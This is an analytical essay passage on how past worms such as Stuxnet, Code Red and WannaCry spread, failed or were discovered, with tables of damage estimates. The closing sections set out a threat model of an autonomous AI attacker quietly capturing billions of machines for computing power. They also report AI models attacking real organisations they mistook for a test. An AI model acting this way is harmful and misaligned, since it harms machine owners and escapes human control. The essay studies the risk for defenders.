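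Accounts of the escape differ. Officials told Sanger that a programming error let the worm onto an engineer's computer at Natanz, and that it spread around the world once the engineer connected to the Internet. In WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), Sanger said that he and his colleagues had at first assumed that intelligence officers released it on the Internet to get it into the plant. Symantec's records suggest a third route, from the five organisations to their business partners. These records are better evidence of how the worm travelled than the memories of officials, one of whom told Obama that they weren't sure who had made the programming change. But the samples cover only part of the outbreak, so they don't rule out that the worm also leaked from Natanz.

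Stuxnet's limits on damage worked much better than its limits on spread. Rowe's *Distinctive Ethical Challenges of Cyberweapons* estimates the collateral damage at $2.9 million, or about $29 for each infected machine that Symantec counted. But the spread ended the attackers' secrecy when a security firm reported the worm in June 2010, a year after the earliest known sample. Obama let the attacks continue, and within weeks a newer version had disabled almost 1,000 of Iran's 5,000 working centrifuges.

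*A control measure framework to limit collateral damage and propagation*, by American military researchers, notes that malware since the Morris worm has often included ways to limit its spread or destroy itself. But James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment points out that many known cyberattacks have been imprecise and harmed bystanders. He adds that the public record may not be representative. Precise attacks are probably under-represented because fewer people notice them.

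### How often errors mattered

Paxson called botched spreading "the norm" and said the harm that worms were meant to do after infecting a machine was usually botched too. Code Red, for instance, was supposed to flood the White House website with traffic, but the White House avoided the attack by changing the site's address.

| Malware | What went wrong for the author | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | copies piled up on each machine | people noticed within hours |
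| Code Red, first version, 2001 | copies repeated one another's work | slow spread, until a corrected version came out a week later |
| Code Red II, 2001 | it crashed one of the versions of Windows it attacked | it worked only on Windows 2000 |
| Slammer, 2003 | many copies missed parts of the Internet | it still infected over 90% of vulnerable machines |
| Blaster, 2003 | it searched for victims poorly | it still infected at least 8 million machines |
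| Stuxnet, 2010 | it spread too far | researchers discovered it |
| WannaCry, 2017 | it contained a kill switch | a researcher stopped it the same day |
| XZ backdoor, 2024 | it slowed logins by half a second | a developer found it before its wide release |

Attackers' errors have done more to expose malware than to limit its spread. Of eight well-known network worms (Morris, Code Red, Slammer, Blaster, Witty, Sasser, Conficker and WannaCry), at least five had an error that slowed or exposed them. But WannaCry is the only one that an error stopped while a great many machines were still left to infect. Slammer and Blaster spread nearly as far as their flaws allowed, and somebody corrected the error in Code Red within a week.

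Some accidents helped the worms. According to Paxson, infected machines with wrong clocks kept spreading Code Red past its programmed stopping date and restarted the outbreak on 1 August.

The true rate of errors is unknown, because malware that fails completely seldom makes the news and malware that works perfectly may never be discovered. Some malware authors were certainly competent. Paxson judged that a professional had written Witty.

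### A worst case of $50 billion

In June 2004, Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson estimated the damage the worst plausible worm could do in the United States by attacking common Windows services. *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion* (Bekker, 2004) describes their method as a crude calculation meant to help society decide how seriously to take the threat. A message on NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, gives their range as $52 billion to $103 billion (*Worst cast worm damage estimates*).

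In his lecture, Paxson put the cost of wiping one computer's disk at $550 or $2,550. At those prices, even the worst case of $50 billion corresponds to between 20 million and 91 million wiped disks, well short of most of the world's computers.

Johansmeyer's *Rewriting History* (2026) compiles the published losses from 24 events since 1998 that each cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. The table lists some of them beside the forecast, which is converted at Johansmeyer's rate for 2004.

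| Event | Loss at the time | Loss in 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Weaver and Paxson's worst case, US only | $50 billion or more | about $96 billion or more |
| SoBig, 2003 | $37 billion | $73 billion |
| MyDoom, 2004 | $38 billion | $72.8 billion |
| Klez, 2001 | $18.9 billion | $39.6 billion |
| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | $15 billion | $32.3 billion |
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | $13 billion |
| WannaCry, 2017 | $4 billion | $5.2 billion |
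| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |

The 24 losses total about $356 billion in 2025 dollars, and 82% of that came from 1998 to 2004. On these figures, two e-mail outbreaks each came within a quarter of the worst case, although their losses are worldwide and the worst-case forecast covers only one country.

The largest figures are the least reliable. For SoBig, MyDoom, Klez and Swen, which make up 57% of the total, Johansmeyer chose estimates that came from mi2g or agreed with its figures. Critics accused mi2g, a British security firm, of exaggerating threats. The NANOG message gives mi2g's figure for MyDoom as $22.6 billion, while Johansmeyer cites $38.5 billion from the same firm. The message's author also doubted that worms added much cost for people who already rebuilt their Windows computers several times a year.

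SoBig and MyDoom spread by e-mail and were not known for destroying data. Either one is unlikely to have cost three-quarters as much as a worm that wiped tens of millions of disks, so mi2g's figures are probably much too high. Johansmeyer admits that many of the sources are poor and presents the tally as a starting point. Without those four events, the tally falls to about $153 billion over 27 years.

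### Resilience, restraint or luck

Johansmeyer sees resilience in these numbers. The full $356 billion is only slightly more than the $320 billion that natural disasters cost in 2024 alone, and no cyber event since 2009 has reached the average loss of $14.8 billion. In War on the Rocks, Johansmeyer argued that cyber damage is easier to reverse than hurricane damage, because a hurricane leaves tens of thousands of places to repair, some of them hard to reach.

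That is a good explanation of why societies recovered from past outbreaks, but it applies less well to Weaver and Paxson's worst case, a worm that spreads very widely and also destroys data. No worm has done both on that scale. Blaster infected millions of machines without wiping them, while Witty damaged the disks of about 12,000. Recovery also depends on having clean machines and backups to restore from. Maersk rebuilt its network after NotPetya with the help of one surviving copy of essential data, in a Ghanaian office that a power cut had disconnected during the attack.

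Forecast losses have grown much faster than actual ones. The University of Delaware's *Concerted Global Cyber Attack Could Disrupt Global Economy* describes a fictional attack called Bashe that hits 600,000 businesses in 24 hours and costs almost $200 billion. In 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London estimated that a broad attack on the financial system would cost $3.5 trillion over five years. Johansmeyer gives such predictions little credence because they extrapolate too far from too little data.

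Restraint explains part of the gap. In *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes*, Johansmeyer writes that fear of a cyber weapon spreading out of control has led to considerable restraint, and he puts the cost of widespread attacks by states at $40 billion over 26 years. That figure matches the sum of his loss estimates for NotPetya, WannaCry and Yaha, a worm from a hacking conflict between India and Pakistan in 2002 and 2003. If those are the attacks he counted, more than half the total comes from a single estimate for Yaha.

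Attackers' restraint did little to keep the early worms from infecting the whole world. Even a far more ambitious attacker would not have found many more machines with the flaw that Slammer exploited. Restraint mattered more in attacks through trusted updates, where intruders had access to many more machines than they used. Luck mattered most with WannaCry and XZ, because no planned defence had stopped either.

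### An attacker without these motives

Restraint works only if every capable attacker exercises it. If each capable group had a 1% chance per year of attempting the largest outbreak it could, the chance of at least one attempt in a given year would be about 10% with ten groups and 63% with a hundred. AI could increase the number of capable groups by supplying skills that people now need years to learn. An attacker who only wants to cause harm also wouldn't need the attack to make a profit.

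An AI system might also attack without any motive a person would recognise. Anthropic's models did this when they mistook real organisations for part of a test. Officials cited by Sanger described Stuxnet's escape similarly, saying it had failed to detect that its surroundings had changed.

An autonomous attacker needs computing power, electricity and working networks, so it has a reason not to destroy them. It has less reason to avoid infecting machines, because it could quietly control billions of them and leave them running, as the operators of television-box botnets do on a smaller scale.

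Malware gets harder to hide as an outbreak grows. If each infected machine has a one in 100,000 chance of leading an expert to the malware, an outbreak of 100,000 machines has a 63% chance of being discovered, and an outbreak of a million is almost certain to be. For an even chance of staying secret on 2.5 billion machines, the attacker would have to keep the risk per machine below one in 3.6 billion. But discovery doesn't stop an outbreak, and a fast attacker may not need secrecy for long.

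When the tested attacker runs on an open-weight model, mistakes still limit it, as they limited the worm that Guan and colleagues built. Fear of retaliation doesn't restrain the attacker itself, so any restraint has to come from the person directing it or from safety training, which that person can remove. The best closed models make fewer mistakes but may refuse to help.

Defenders should not count on the stronger attacker's mistakes or motives to protect them. This attacker would rarely fail, could test its methods in advance and might correct an error during the outbreak. Its need for computing power would probably discourage it from crashing the Internet, but would also give it a reason to capture more machines.
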